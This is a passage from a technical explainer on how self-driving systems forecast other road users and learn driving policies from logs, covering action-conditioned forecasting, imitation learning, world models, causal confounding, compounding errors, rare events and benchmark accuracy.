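The score $S$ covers progress, comfort and keeping clear of others. The second term penalises distance from the anchor, because the forecast was made for the anchor and becomes unreliable further away. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the vehicle's progress score in a set of difficult scenes rose by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points.

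They tested the planner in nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs. On 30 lane changes in traffic, it scored 89.1 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for the best earlier planner. To isolate the effect of conditioning forecasts on the vehicle's plans, they gave the same planner forecasts that ignored those plans. The lane-change score fell by 4.4 points, entirely because the vehicle made less progress, and its collision scores did not change. In the difficult scenes, which involve less negotiation with other drivers, the score rose by 0.14 points. In these tests, conditioning helped the vehicle get through traffic, but there was no evidence that it prevented collisions.

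SMART takes 17 milliseconds for each half-second step, or 172 for the usual ten, and the rest of the planning adds about 64. A new plan therefore takes nearly a quarter of a second, even with all five anchors running in parallel.

### The risk of expecting others to give way

Action-conditioned forecasts can make a vehicle too assertive, according to *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026). The forecaster treats the vehicle's path as fixed, which makes the vehicle a leader and everyone else a follower, so it tends to predict that others will adapt to avoid a collision. The logs contain few crashes, which probably strengthens this tendency, because a network trained on almost no collisions is unlikely to predict one. In the merging example, suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the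 other driver will make room, when the true figure is 50%. The vehicle merges at a true expected cost of 2.5, although the cost of waiting is only 2.

Their remedy is to consider several possible reactions to each plan. The planner generates many variations of its current plan and groups similar ones together. For each group, SMART generates several possible reactions. The planner weights these by their probabilities, estimates the risk of collision and adds it to the plan's penalty. If 55% of drivers make room, a planner that uses only the most likely reaction treats this driver as certain to do so and gives merging a penalty of zero. Counting the other 45% raises the penalty to 2.25, and the vehicle waits.

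The method also favours plans that reveal what the other driver intends. If the vehicle edges towards the lane, the other car will probably either slow down or clearly hold its speed. The forecasts for such a plan are less spread out, which lowers the estimated risk, so the planner tends to choose it. If the other car does not slow down, the predicted probability that it will keep going rises and the planner backs off.

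Mustafa and colleagues compared five planners in nuPlan, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five planners used the same forecaster and basic planning method. They ran each planner 20 times in each situation.

| Planner | Collisions, on-ramp merge | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Forecasts ignore the vehicle's plans | 10% | 5% | 15% |
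| Forecasts use only its previous plan | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Only the most likely reaction counts | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Probabilities stay fixed over the planning period | 15% | 10% | 30% |

The on-ramp results support the objection, since the three simpler planners with conditioned forecasts collided more often than the planner that ignored its own influence. In the left turn, however, two of those three also got stuck more often than that planner, so overconfidence was not their only problem. With only 20 runs per planner, each collision changes a rate by five percentage points, and a planner with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to about 14%. In a further test, merging into an adjacent lane, the reported success rates are 75% for the proposed method and 37.5% for the planner that ignores its influence. The second figure cannot come from the stated 20 runs, because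 it would mean 7.5 successes.

The remedy still depends on accurate probabilities. To save computing time, the software samples only from the most likely movements at each step, so it may leave out the rare case in which a driver speeds up to close the gap. Edging into a lane to see how another driver responds also leaves that driver with less time to react.

### Imitation learning

Imitation learning needs no forecast of other drivers' reactions. A policy network receives the scene $s$, and training minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$ to make the recorded driver's action $a^*$ as probable as possible. On the road, the vehicle follows the path that the network outputs.

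The best-known early attempt at this scale was Waymo's ChauffeurNet, which Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale described in 2018. It took in top-down images showing the road, traffic lights, planned route and other road users, and was trained to predict the path that the human driver took next. The researchers found that plain imitation was not enough to handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples, partly because good drivers rarely get into the positions from which a policy has to recover.

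ChauffeurNet synthesised some of the examples missing from its recorded driving data. In part of the training data, it shifted the car away from its recorded path and trained the network to return smoothly. Some of these altered paths hit other cars or left the road, so the training included losses that penalised collisions and off-road driving. ChauffeurNet also hid the car's past movement in some examples, because the network could otherwise do well in training by continuing whatever the car had been doing. These changes taught the policy to recover from its own errors, but the other cars in the altered scenes still moved as they had in the log, so the policy could not learn how they would have responded.

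Learning by imitation also gives the most weight to the most common behavior. Distelzweig and colleagues note that in interactive scenes, sets of plans learned this way have scored lower than a simple lane-following rule.

### World models

A world model, which generates possible futures for a scene, learns from the same logs in a different way. With $o_{\le t}$ for the recordings up to time $t$ and $a_t$ for the vehicle's action, the model learns a distribution

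$$p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},a_t),$$

and the training target is what the sensors recorded next. Repeating the step produces a longer scene, and changing the actions produces an alternative version of it. A planner could compare such versions while driving, but developers mostly describe using world models away from the road, to train and test policies.

Waymo (2026) describes a model that generates camera images and lidar data together. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo started from general video because a simulator trained only on Waymo's driving could learn only from situations its cars had met. Engineers can change the vehicle's actions, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe the scene they want in words. Waymo says they can, for example, replay a real drive in which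 the vehicle yielded, to see whether it could safely have driven more confidently.

The answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted. General videos can teach a model what a tornado or an elephant looks like, but they probably contain little about how a driver in Phoenix responds when a robotaxi doesn't yield. Waymo's announcement shows that the generated scenes stay realistic when the vehicle leaves its recorded route, but it does not compare the reactions of generated drivers with those of real ones. If engineers specify the other driver's behaviour, they can test how the vehicle copes with it but learn nothing about how likely that behaviour is.

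Wayve has developed a series of world models called GAIA. *GAIA-2* (2025) can generate a scene from scratch, continue one from past images or alter part of an existing one. In December 2025, Autonomous Vehicle International reported Wayve's claim that, in early studies, tests in GAIA-3, the next model, closely matched results from real driving. That is more useful evidence than realistic images, though a match in ordinary traffic would be weak evidence that the model correctly predicts the effects of actions that real drivers avoid.

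### Reinforcement learning in simulation

Reinforcement learning lets a policy try actions and learn from their consequences. The policy drives in a simulator and receives a reward $r_t$ at each step, for example a small one for progress and a large negative one for a collision. Training adjusts it to maximise the expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. There is no recorded action to copy. The policy can attempt a merge that no sensible driver would risk, crash, and become less likely to try it again. On the road, it outputs actions in the same way as a policy trained by imitation.

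A policy can learn the effects of its own actions in simulation only if the simulated traffic responds to them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares driving through replayed logs to stepping into a video, because the surrounding cars don't react to what the vehicle does. Developers can write rules for how the simulated cars respond, or use a forecaster trained on logs to move them. With a forecaster, the policy trains on any errors in the cars' reactions. If the cars give way more readily than real drivers do, pushing in will earn higher rewards in the simulator than it should, and the policy will learn to do it.

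In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other cars, so training depends less on logs. But the copies can develop habits that human drivers do not share. Distelzweig and colleagues report that one such policy, TerraZero, scored higher than INTERACT on 80 unusual scenes (70.9 against 58.3) but lower on the full set of 335 (71.3 against 79.1).

Simulation can also make dangerous situations more frequent, but the situations must remain plausible. Gong, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) that software that searches for ways to create danger often makes other drivers behave unrealistically. Their method learns to turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones by matching examples from simulation and real driving.

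### How developers say they combine the methods

Tesla relies on a single end-to-end network. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI software, explained why in a talk and a post on X in October 2025. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he contrasted this with most competitors, which use separate software for perception, planning and control. He said that the network can learn subtle value judgements from examples of real driving, and that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are hard to define. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) lists large amounts of data and neural simulation as the other main parts of the approach. A summary by Sawyer Merritt, who posts news about Tesla, adds that Tesla's learned simulator generates all eight camera views, and that the company considers evaluation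 the hardest problem because models that do well offline may fail on the road.

Wayve also trains end to end on a large body of driving data, mainly because it expects that approach to scale. According to Kembhavi's *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels* (2025), the company added world models because road testing is expensive and an improving system has to drive further and further before it makes enough mistakes to measure.

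NVIDIA went beyond imitation because it remains brittle in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few examples to copy. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a policy that writes a short explanation of its decision before it outputs a path for about the next six seconds. Training has three stages. The first teaches a model that already handles images and text to output vehicle movements. The second trains it on recorded drives with written explanations, such as slowing down because the car ahead has stopped. Human annotators must find the causes in the two seconds before the decision, so that they don't cite anything the driver could not yet have seen. The third stage uses reinforcement learning to reward good explanations, actions that match them, and good paths.

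NVIDIA reports that a driving policy that outputs explanations along with paths had 25% fewer close encounters and 35% fewer departures from the road in closed-loop simulation than a version that output only paths. The explanations cover why the vehicle should act, but the policy does not separately forecast how other road users will respond.

Waymo trains its models with logs, simulation and reinforcement learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that developers adapt to drive, to simulate traffic and to evaluate driving. They then train smaller versions that are fast enough to run in the car and in large-scale simulation. The onboard model predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path, though Waymo does not say whether the predictions change with each candidate path. Reinforcement learning takes place in the simulator,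 where the model that evaluates driving, which Waymo calls the Critic, provides rewards and penalties.

Waymo trains the whole system end to end but keeps explicit lists of objects and road features inside it so that engineers can check planned paths, run simulations efficiently and give the driving policy clear feedback. A separate runtime guard checks planned actions during driving and overrides unsafe ones. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that even the best AI models still produce false outputs and that a car on the road cannot start again after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because, as Axios points out, a simpler route to self-driving would help newer rivals catch up.

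Waymo used to depend on recordings of human drivers, but its vehicles have now driven far more miles autonomously than manually. The Critic searches the logs of these autonomous drives for poor decisions, and developers generate better alternatives as new training examples. These logs show how people react to a Waymo vehicle driving itself, which recordings of human drivers could not, but they contain only reactions to moves the software made.

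## What theory shows about acting on patterns in past driving

Driving logs contain only the moves that a driver or the software chose to make, usually for a reason. A vehicle that chooses for different reasons can get different results from the same moves. Researchers have worked out several consequences of this mathematically. Some of the resulting errors shrink as developers collect more data, while others stay the same.

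### Confounding

Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting to pull out of a side road in front of an approaching car. In half of such encounters the other driver is already slowing down slightly, but the forecaster does not receive this information. Human drivers do notice it. They pull out in 90% of the cases where the other driver is slowing and in 10% of the rest. The other driver then yields in 98% of the cases where he was already slowing and in 30% of the others. A log of 1,000 encounters would contain these numbers:

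| Other driver | Encounters | Recorded driver pulled out | Other driver then yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already slowing | 500 | 450 | 441 |
| Not slowing | 500 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 456 |

The forecaster can learn only from the totals, in which the other driver yielded after 91% of pull-outs. But if the vehicle pulls out in all 1,000 encounters, the other driver yields in only 490 + 150 = 640 of them, or 64%. He fails to yield in the other 36%, four times the 9% in the logs.

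The slowing is a confounder, because it influences both the decision to pull out and the apparent result of pulling out. The theory of causality developed by Judea Pearl writes $do(a)$ for an action that someone takes regardless of its usual causes. With $z$ for whether the other driver is slowing, the two probabilities are

$$P(\text{yield}\mid \text{pull out})=\sum_z P(\text{yield}\mid \text{pull out},z)\,P(z\mid \text{pull out})=0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.30=0.912,$$

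$$P(\text{yield}\mid do(\text{pull out}))=\sum_z P(\text{yield}\mid \text{pull out},z)\,P(z)=0.5\times0.98+0.5\times0.30=0.64.$$

The 64% and 91% figures differ only in how they weight the two kinds of encounter. A planner needs the 64% figure but would get 91% from the logs. A larger log of the same kind would only make the 91% estimate more precise. An open-loop test would not reveal the error either, because the recordings that developers set aside for testing contain the same pattern.

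The argument assumes that the forecaster lacks the information that human drivers used. If the sensors pick up the slowing and the network learns to use it, the forecast becomes 98% for cars that are slowing and 30% for cars that are not, and both are correct. Better sensing is therefore a remedy, provided the logs contain enough pull-outs in front of cars that were not slowing. The example has 50. If human drivers had pulled out in front of only 0.1% of those cars, 1,000 encounters would contain an average of 0.5 such pull-outs, and the 30% would be a guess.

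### Clues from the vehicle's own future

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) explains that an action-conditioned forecaster can make a similar mistake even when the sensors miss nothing. In training, the forecaster receives the path of a driver who was reacting to others as he went, so the later part of the path contains clues about their behaviour. If he accelerated smoothly through a junction, for example, the other car had probably given way. The forecaster then applies the same rule to a path that the planner is only considering, as if the other driver knew in advance what the vehicle would do.

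Tang and colleagues showed this in a simulation of two cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s. In their model of driver behaviour, the car that would arrive sooner has priority and the other prepares to stop. The human's car would arrive in 1.9 seconds and the robot's in 3, so the robot would normally yield. Instead, the robot accelerates hard to 10 m/s.

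They first calculated the forecast from traffic in which both cars followed the model. A car in the robot's position would mostly speed up like this only when the other car had already fallen behind, so the forecast was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When they then ran the manoeuvre 10,000 times, the human's car sometimes did not yield, and when it did, it began braking much later than the forecast implied. The simulated driver follows a simple formula with random variation, so the experiment shows that the error can occur but not how often it would with real drivers.

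To look for the same error in a real forecaster, they tested Trajectron++, a well-known network that accepts a planned path for the vehicle, on the nuScenes recordings. They split the 6-second path into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first 2 seconds. The later parts should contribute nothing, because what the vehicle does after the first 2 seconds cannot affect what others do during them. But they provided about 40% of the improvement in predicted position at 2 seconds. The total improvement averaged only about 6 cm but varied widely between scenes, which fits the fact that road users in most traffic are not negotiating with each other.

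The leak came from a part of the network that summarised the whole planned path before making the forecast. When the researchers blocked it, the later parts of the path contributed almost nothing to the forecast. The best-of-six errors barely changed, but the likelihood score got worse. Compared with a version that ignored the planned path, the leaking network scored 13% better and the repaired one only 5% better. A likelihood score normally rewards honest probabilities, but here it rewards probabilities that answer the wrong question, because the recorded drivers' actions were not independent of what the others did. Tang and colleagues conclude that the biased kind of forecaster will always score better on recorded traffic if accuracy is the only measure. Tolstaya and colleagues' network also receives the whole path at once, so some of its 10% gain could come from a similar leak.

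Developers can avoid the leak by forecasting everyone step by step and overwriting only the vehicle's own movement, as INTERACT does. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same method. One of its demonstrations replaced a car's recorded accelerations with five seconds of constant braking. The forecasts for most other vehicles hardly changed, because the model had learned that this car did not affect them. But the method removes only clues that come from the future. If the human drivers noticed something in the present situation that the network did not receive, as in the side-road example, a step-by-step forecast is still biased.

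*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) provides some evidence on the other side. Its planner did better with forecasts conditioned on its plans than with forecasts that ignored them, and nearly as well as when it knew other road users' recorded futures. However, the tests used recorded scenes. The recorded futures fit the path the human driver chose, so a planner that imitates that driver well gets accurate forecasts. The tests cannot show what happens when the planner chooses a path the driver would have avoided.

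World models trained on the same logs have the same problem, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a "prediction-intervention mismatch" in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*. A car at a left turn might wait, creep forward or accelerate, but a recording shows how others responded to only one of these actions. Whether a world model generates the right responses to the other two depends on causal assumptions. The researchers want developers to state these assumptions and suggest supporting them with interactive simulation, controlled experiments or natural experiments, in which the action happens to vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments of its own.

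### Causal confusion in imitation

Imitation learning can also go wrong because a policy has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car that has a brake indicator on its dashboard. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the indicator is lit whenever the driver is braking, so the first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the indicator. On the road, the indicator lights up only after the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. The second network has to predict braking from what caused it, such as a pedestrian.

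The dashboard light is easy to cover, but a car's recent movement carries nearly the same information, and a driving policy may need movement data for other purposes. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and its policy makes ten decisions a second, the driver's action is the same as the previous one in 299 of 300 decisions. A policy that always repeats the previous action would never drive off, yet it would match the driver's action 99.7% of the time.

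*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. Its remedy specifically targets the previous action and needs only recordings. De Haan and colleagues had proposed a more general remedy, which trains one network to drive with many subsets of its inputs. It then finds the subset that works by either asking an expert what to do in selected situations or letting the policies drive and comparing the results. Both are much easier in a video game than in traffic, where, as the paper acknowledges, nobody may want to put the expert into the dangerous situations that matter most.

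The paper's evidence on driving comes from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in a realistic-looking video game. They trained the same network with and without the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the human's actions (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
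| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The version with past positions predicted the recorded actions better, but it drove only about half as far and collided about twice as often. Its collision counts varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation was 5.7), so the exact ratio is unreliable. But de Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in simpler tasks, where they deliberately added the previous action to the input. In the game Pong, the policy with this extra information had a lower error on recorded play but scored worse when it played the game.

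The theory behind this assumes that each input either causes the driver's actions or merely correlates with them. Camera images and most real traffic information do not divide this way. The car's speed, for example, both affects the driver's next action and reflects his last one. Later work has looked for ways to distinguish causes from correlates without consulting an expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, do this by choosing the system's starting state, and prove that under certain assumptions their method never hides an input that the expert used. They tested it on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simple robot arm.

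### Errors that compound

A policy trained to imitate recorded driving can drift into situations unlike those in the recordings, where its mistakes tend to lead to more mistakes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how large the resulting error can get.

Suppose a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. Each step of a drive costs between 0 and 1, and the drive has $T$ steps. The total cost $J$ then satisfies

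$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2.$$

If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the extra cost would be at most $\varepsilon T$. A 10-second manoeuvre with ten decisions a second has $T=100$ steps. At an error rate of $\varepsilon=0.001$, the extra cost would then be at most 0.1 on average. When mistakes can lead to further mistakes, the bound is $\varepsilon T^2=10$, a hundred times higher.

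The worst case can occur. If the policy's error rate averages 0.001 over 100 steps and all of its errors happen at the first step, it gets that step wrong 10% of the time. If it cannot recover, each of the 100 steps then costs 1, and the average cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the manoeuvre instead, and the policy still never recovers, the average cost is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the manoeuvre doubles the cost of independent mistakes but quadruples the bound.

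In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the policy drive during training, have an expert label each situation with the action they would have taken, add these examples to the training set and repeat. The policy therefore learns from the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If its error rate in the situations it encounters is $\varepsilon$, and one wrong action followed by expert driving adds at most $u$ to the total cost, the bound on the extra cost falls to $u\varepsilon T$. With $u=3$, the 10-second manoeuvre has an extra cost of at most 0.3. The paper tests the method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. In traffic, $u$ is small for a slight drift within the lane but large for a mistake that leads to a crash, because even an expert could not recover.

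A later analysis makes the quadratic growth look less inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study ordinary imitation learning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that most driving policies of this kind use. Earlier analyses limited the chance of an error at a single step, then multiplied by the number of steps at which an error could occur and again by the number of steps it could spoil. Foster and colleagues instead limit the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a whole drive, and show that this limit need not grow with the length of the drive. For $n$ recorded drives and a set of $|\Pi|$ possible policies, the bound on extra cost improves from roughly

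$$\frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{n}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If $\log|\Pi|/n$ is 0.001, a 100-step drive has a bound of 0.1 instead of 10. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators do worse relative to the expert, after scores were adjusted for length.

Three assumptions limit how far this result applies to driving. The set of policies must contain one that behaves exactly like the expert, which is impossible if the expert reacted to something the sensors did not record. The same network must make the decision at every step, which is normal in driving. The expert must also always do the same thing in the same situation, which human drivers do not. For experts who vary, the paper shows that quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable.

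Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, raise a more basic objection. The guarantee that Foster and colleagues give relies on a kind of agreement with the expert that a network cannot achieve when it outputs a steering angle. A policy that chooses between moves in a game can match the expert exactly, but a steering angle is continuous, so the network will nearly always be slightly off. It then matters whether these small differences die out or grow.

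They prove that the differences can grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own and the expert is smooth and predictable. For example, an error of 1 cm that grows by 5% per step reaches 1.3 m after 100 steps. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. Each system's expert keeps it stable but would destabilise the other, and a simple policy that imitates the experts closely enough must destabilise one of the systems. A policy that does nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the experts. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid the problem.

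This result describes the worst case, for systems built to be difficult. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, and its results did not get worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to limit the growth of errors. A policy can carry out a short sequence of actions before choosing again, or choose randomly in a way that depends on the situation, and both reduced the growth of errors in their simulation. Recordings in which the expert's paths are sufficiently spread out also prevent it. The shifted paths in ChauffeurNet's training data may have helped for a similar reason. Many driving policies output several seconds of path at once, but a vehicle that replans several times a second follows only the start of each path.

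### Situations missing from the logs

Collecting more data does help with rare situations, but slowly. If a situation occurs on average once in $D$ kilometres, independently of when it last occurred, a log of $L$ kilometres misses it with probability

$$P(\text{absent})=e^{-L/D}.$$

A situation that occurs once in 10 million km is missing from a log of 1 million km with probability $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. A fleet that drives 100 million km will encounter it about ten times.

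There may be a great many such situations, though one alone would hardly matter. Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, made this argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). If the distribution of surprises has a heavy tail, meaning very many kinds of event that are each extremely rare, then repeatedly driving until something fails and fixing it may never make a vehicle safe enough.

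Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, each of which occurs once in 10 million km. Together they occur once every 10,000 km. A log of 1 million km will contain about 95 of the kinds. Even if engineers perfect the vehicle's response to all 95, it will still meet a situation missing from the log about every 11,000 km. A log ten times as long would raise that distance to about 27,000 km. But if there are also 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million km, the longer log will miss about 90% of those, and the missed ones alone will occur about once every 11,000 km.

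Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a rare situation can be a combination of common things. Every training set contains stop signs, poles and pedestrians. If the sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the vehicle should stop, let him cross if he wants to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until he turns the sign around. The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of things in them. Koopman also compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A million tickets would probably not include a jackpot, although jackpots are the most important outcome.

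Developers do not have to record every situation, because a network may respond correctly to one that was not in its training data. A vehicle that has learned to brake for a mattress in the road will probably brake for a sofa. The calculated rate of unrecorded situations is therefore higher than the rate of failures, by an unknown factor, and it depends on how finely one divides situations into kinds. Koopman accepts that the aim is to cover enough situations rather than all of them. In his judgement the industry is at least a decade from that, if it is possible, and for now it relies on remote human assistants to handle the rest. This works only if the vehicle detects when it needs help, and he considers learned systems prone to overconfidence in exactly those situations.

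Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), researchers at Mobileye, similarly argue in *Driving The Long Tail* that collecting more data and training larger models is too slow a way to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. They propose searching for failures separately from fixing them, with a tool Mobileye built, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. A companion piece, Mobileye's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, supports their argument with an analysis of a simplified network, which learns more slowly when rare situations also allow several correct responses. For example, two drivers may both be right to take different paths through a complicated junction, so a single recording does not determine what the vehicle should do.

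Developers can also add extra examples of rare situations to the training data, but Ma and colleagues point out that the forecaster's probabilities then need recalibration. Recalibration cannot add a hazard that the model does not represent. If no candidate path has a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, changing the paths' probabilities will not make the vehicle slow down for one.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

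People may change how they drive once they have met enough automated vehicles. The arguments so far treat other road users' behaviour as fixed, even if the logs misrepresent it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that influence what they forecast because someone acts on them. For example, buyers and sellers use house-price estimates to agree on prices. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that deploying such a model is a causal intervention, so data from before deployment may not describe what happens afterwards.

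This goes further than an action-conditioned forecast, which covers how a driver responds to one manoeuvre. Here the responses themselves change over months, as drivers learn what to expect from the vehicles. Developers would observe a distribution shift and would normally respond by retraining on new logs. The new forecaster makes the vehicles behave differently, drivers adjust again, and the developers retrain once more. Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of the forecaster, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the traffic that results when vehicles act on it, and $\ell$ for the training loss. A forecaster is "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the traffic that it produces:

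$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

In a simple case, repeated retraining can lead to a forecast that matches how drivers behave. Suppose a model predicts that a share $p$ of drivers will make room for a merging self-driving vehicle. A higher $p$ makes the vehicles push in more often, so more drivers lose patience and refuse. Let the actual share who make room be $0.9-0.5p$. Developers who start with 80% from old logs will find that only 50% make room. When they retrain on that figure, the vehicles become more cautious and the share rises to 65%. The next two rounds give 57.5% and about 61%, and the process settles at 60%, where the predicted and actual shares are equal.

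If drivers react more strongly, the forecast does not settle. If the share were $1.32-1.2p$, the forecast and the actual share would still agree at 60%, but a first forecast of 70% would lead to a share of 48%, and successive retraining would lead to 74% and then 43%. Each retraining overshoots by more than the last. In general, retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and people's behaviour changes only moderately with the forecast.

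Even a stable forecaster may be a bad one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible in a certain sense, however the predictions influence events, but that such predictions are often undesirable. Suppose a forecaster expects no drivers to make room, so the self-driving vehicles always wait at the end of the ramp. Drivers notice this and stop making room for them. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but the vehicles remain stuck. A forecaster that expected most drivers to make room might have been equally accurate, in traffic where most of them did. Developers therefore cannot use calibration to decide which of the two forecasters is better.

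*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for a stable point. It argues that applied machine learning always changes what it describes, so institutions should keep watching and adjusting. For driving, the difference may be small in practice, because a developer who retrains regularly has to monitor how people behave around the vehicles in either case. The mathematics indicates when retraining could make matters worse, but it assumes that behaviour depends only on the current forecaster. Drivers also remember earlier versions and meet vehicles from several companies. Only observation can establish whether people treat robotaxis differently at all.

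### The size of the effects

These results do not establish how large the effects are on real roads, because each result depends on assumed quantities. In the side-road example, the gap between 91% and 64% depended on how strongly the hidden slowing influenced the recorded drivers. If they had pulled out in 60% of the cases where the other driver was slowing and in 40% of the rest, the yielding rate in the logs would be 71%, only seven points above the true 64%. A forecaster that did not receive the slowing as an input would learn the 91% or the 71%, but its data would not reveal how far either figure is from 64%.

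The other results leave similar gaps. An error rate of 0.001 can mean an extra cost of 0.1 or of 10, depending on how well the policy recovers from its errors. Nobody knows how many kinds of rare situation there are, or how many of them a given network would handle correctly anyway. Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly drivers adjust to the vehicles, which may differ between cities.

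Some of these quantities are also hard to measure safely. Measuring the 64% directly, for example, would mean pulling out in front of approaching cars at random and counting how many drivers yield.

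## Tests of forecasts against recorded traffic

Researchers can answer some questions that theory leaves open without road tests, because a driving log shows what every road user did next. They give a forecasting model the start of a recording and compare its forecast with the rest. On ordinary recordings, the closest of six forecast paths now ends a little over a metre from the road user's true position on average. When researchers alter the recordings or select unusual manoeuvres, the errors can be many times larger.

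### How a test runs, and current accuracy

In this kind of open-loop test, a scoring program runs the forecaster on recordings held back from training and averages its errors over all scenes. Every forecaster runs on the same scenes, and developers can repeat the test after each change to the software. The test also takes little computing time. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a forecaster that takes 33 milliseconds for 16 road users on one graphics card. At that speed, forecasts for 100,000 road users take about three and a half minutes.

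SHARP's results on Argoverse 2 are close to the best published. The table compares them with those of Vivekanandan and colleagues, who also tested on Waymo's recordings.

| Forecaster | Benchmark | Time ahead | Final error, closest of six | Final error, top-ranked path | Scenes missed by all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prutsch and colleagues | Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 1.19 m | 3.85 m | 14% |
| Vivekanandan and colleagues | Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 1.33 m | 4.37 m | 17% |
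| Vivekanandan and colleagues | Waymo | average of 3, 5 and 8 s | 1.11 m | not reported | 14% |

The 3.85 m figure comes from a separate set of Argoverse 2 recordings. Other forecasters in the same Waymo comparison have errors between 1.09 m and 1.23 m. Waymo's benchmark averages errors over three time horizons, so the error at 8 seconds alone is larger.

A car at a steady 40 mph covers 107 m in six seconds, so even an error of 3.85 m is less than 4% of the distance. But during a drive nobody knows which of the six candidates will turn out closest, so a planner has to consider all six or use the top-ranked one and accept an error of nearly a car's length.

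The Argoverse 2 figures also come from tests in which the forecaster has tracked the road user for five seconds. A cyclist who appears from behind a van may have been in view for less than one second. Prutsch and colleagues tested shorter histories on their own forecaster, SHARP, and on DeMo, which does slightly better on the standard test. With three seconds of history instead of five, DeMo's closest-of-six error rose from 1.19 m to 1.78 m, and SHARP's rose from 1.20 m to 1.44 m. With only one second, SHARP's error was 1.48 m, but it would have been 2.55 m without special training on short histories. The error also depends on where the test cuts the recording. Given three seconds of history, SHARP had an error of 1.18 m when it forecast from the fourth second of each recording and 1.44 m when it forecast from the fifth.

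### Waymo's scaling study

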